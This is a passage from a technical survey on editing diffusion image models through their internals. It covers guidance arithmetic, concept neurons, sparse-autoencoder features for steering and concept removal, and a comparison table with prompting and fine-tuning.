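Diffusion models don't have these style channels, and editing their activations involves more choices. The network runs once for every denoising step, so the editor must decide which steps to change. Each later step starts from the altered picture and can strengthen the edit or undo it. The prompt also affects every step, so it can keep pulling the picture towards content the editor wants to remove.

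With classifier-free guidance, a feature's effect also depends on whether it is edited in the run with the prompt, the run without it, or both. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the estimate with the prompt, c, and the one without it, u, for example by computing u + 5(c − u). Suppose turning on a feature raises an estimate by 1. Turning it on in both runs raises the result by only 1, because the difference between c and u stays the same. Turning it on only in the run with the prompt raises the result by 5. Adding the feature in that run and subtracting it in the other, which lowers u by 1, raises the result by 9.

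### Concept neurons

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for what they call concept neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are individual weights in the attention layers rather than units, and switching them off makes a subject appear.

The user supplies a few photographs, usually three to five, of a particular subject, such as their own cat. The program gives it an invented name and calculates a loss L, which measures how badly the model reconstructs the subject from noise when the prompt contains that name. A second term in the loss checks that the model can still draw other cats. For each weight θ, the program then calculates

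θ × ∂L/∂θ.

If the product of a weight and its gradient is positive, shrinking the weight towards zero reduces the loss. For example, if θ = −2 and the gradient is −0.5, the product is 1. Shrinking the weight to −1.8 changes the loss by about 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. The program repeats the calculation as the weights shrink, adds up the products for each weight, and sets a weight to zero if its total is large enough.

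For one subject, the method switched off an average of 1.32% of the weights in the attention layers. The program only has to store their positions, which takes about 1.4 megabytes. In one layer, the weights for a cat and a wooden pot overlapped by only 2.42%, and switching off both sets let the model draw the two subjects together.

The model had presumably never seen this particular cat, although the term "concept neuron" suggests that it already contained the subject. The method is perhaps better described as a restricted form of fine-tuning, in which each weight is either kept or set to zero. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues got about equally good results when they adjusted the same weights more finely instead of setting them to zero.

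### Learning features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to find better variables in a network that has already been trained. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once, then reconstructs the activations from that list. If h is the list of activations at one position, the autoencoder computes

s = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c) and h′ = W_dec s + b.

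Here s is the list of feature strengths, b and c are lists of constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − h′‖². Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer, and the autoencoder approximates h as a sum of a few such directions.

Learned features address the case in which a layer has fewer units than concepts. In the earlier example, a layer with two units represented five concepts as five directions. A good autoencoder would learn one feature for each direction. If only a door is present, h is (0.31, 0.95), the door feature has a strength of 1 and the tree feature has a strength of 0. Removing the tree feature then leaves the door intact, whereas setting the first unit to zero damaged it.

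The amount subtracted still matters. If the editor subtracts a full tree, (1, 0), where there is only a door, the activations become (−0.69, 0.95). The later layers in the example would decode this as grass at strength 0.81 and a door at only 0.38. An editor can avoid this by subtracting no more of a feature than is present.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four steps. They recorded what each of four transformer blocks added to the forming picture at every position in a 16 by 16 grid. Doing this for 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million lists of activations per block. Their best autoencoders have 5,120 features for each block and keep only the 160 strongest at each position.

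To turn a feature up or down, the program changes the block's output at chosen positions:

new output = old output + A × f,

where f is the feature's direction and A is the strength at that position. A is positive to add the feature, negative to subtract it and zero where the user hasn't painted.

The researchers compared editing learned features with editing neurons by transferring content between pictures. For example, they generated a pig and a bunny from the same noise with nearly identical prompts. A segmentation network marked the two animals, and the program subtracted some of one animal's features and added some of the other's. LPIPS measured how much the edited picture differed from the original, and CLIP measured how well it matched the other prompt. Across nine kinds of edit and 296 pairs of prompts, editing learned features allowed finer control than editing neurons or adding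 the whole difference in activations.

The comparison used pairs whose masks the researchers had checked by hand to make sure they covered the right content. It therefore tests transfer under good conditions, and an editor who must find a feature without an example picture may do worse.

Features from one transformer block worked best for adding, removing and changing objects, while those from another were better for colour, background and style. Although the autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, their features also worked in the four-step version and in the original many-step Stable Diffusion XL. The set of active features soon stopped changing much between steps, which makes it easier to apply the same edit throughout.

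### Removing concepts with learned features

Learned features can also block unwanted content. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained autoencoders on activations from a diffusion model and suppressed the features linked to a concept during generation. They reported the best results at the time on UnlearnCanvas, a test of concept removal, and could remove several concepts one after another. The method slows generation by about 10%. It is less accurate for concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, so blocking a new concept may require training another autoencoder.

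*SAEmnesia* (2025) criticises this approach because an autoencoder trained without labels may spread one concept over several features. The editor then has to find a large enough set of features, as with the 20 tree units. The paper proposes training the autoencoder with labels to tie each concept more closely to its own feature. This could make concepts easier to remove, but it gives up one of the main advantages of learned features, that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to label.

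The 2026 concept-removal method by Kumar and colleagues also uses learned features. But a feature's name may describe only some of what the feature responds to, as the varied pictures by Zhou and colleagues suggest. *D-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers, and *ESSI* (2026) is about searching for concepts among their features. Search matters because four blocks with 5,120 features each already give an editor 20,480 to choose from.

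### Prompts, reference images and fine-tuning

Most people who use image generators describe the picture in a prompt and reword it to change the result, rather than editing activations. Prompting requires no labels or knowledge of the network, but it is imprecise. Replacing "pig" with "bunny" can also change the background, and words can't easily specify exactly what someone's own cat looks like.

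A reference image can supply such details. If the model doesn't reproduce the subject well enough, the user can fine-tune it on a few photographs. Liu and colleagues compared three such methods with their own. Textual Inversion learns only a new word for the prompt. Custom Diffusion also changes some attention weights and stores 72 megabytes, while DreamBooth retrains the whole diffusion model and stores 3.3 gigabytes.

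Fine-tuning can preserve a subject's appearance well, but combining subjects is harder. DreamBooth's score for likeness to the subjects fell from 0.731 with one subject to 0.597 with four, and its score for matching the prompt fell from 0.344 to 0.238. Some subjects disappeared from the pictures. Concept neurons scored higher than DreamBooth with four subjects, but their scores also fell, from 0.725 to 0.653 for likeness and from 0.361 to 0.285 for matching the prompt.

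The table compares the main options, including the unit and weight edits from earlier sections. The effort figures come from the published experiments and cover different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide.

| What the user changes | Precision | Cost and labels | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in a GAN layer | Chosen positions on a coarse grid | Segmentation labels and a search for each object | Later layers suppress edits; units serve several concepts |
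| Latent direction from labels | Whole picture | A classifier and about 20,000 extreme examples per attribute | Age, gender and glasses change together; large moves change identity |
| Principal component | Whole picture, narrower with selected layers | Two minutes for StyleGAN, then naming by hand | Mixed properties; no effect on some pictures |
| Style channel | Often one attribute in one region, but no choice of position | 10 to 30 examples, or segmentation labels | No clean control for 10 of 26 attributes; fewer local channels in bedrooms |
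| Rule in a layer's weights | All later pictures with a matching context | About eight seconds and a few marked pictures | Little protection for rare contexts; poor at new shapes |
| Concept neurons | One named subject | Three to five photographs; about 1.4 megabytes | Likeness falls as subjects are added |
| Autoencoder feature | Chosen positions on a 16 by 16 grid | Activations from 1.5 million prompts, then a search for the feature | One concept can occupy several features; conflicts with the prompt |
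| Prompt or reference image | Whole picture | No training or labels | Unrequested changes; details that are hard to describe |
| Fine-tuned model | One named subject | Three to five photographs; up to 3.3 gigabytes | Subjects disappear when the user combines several |
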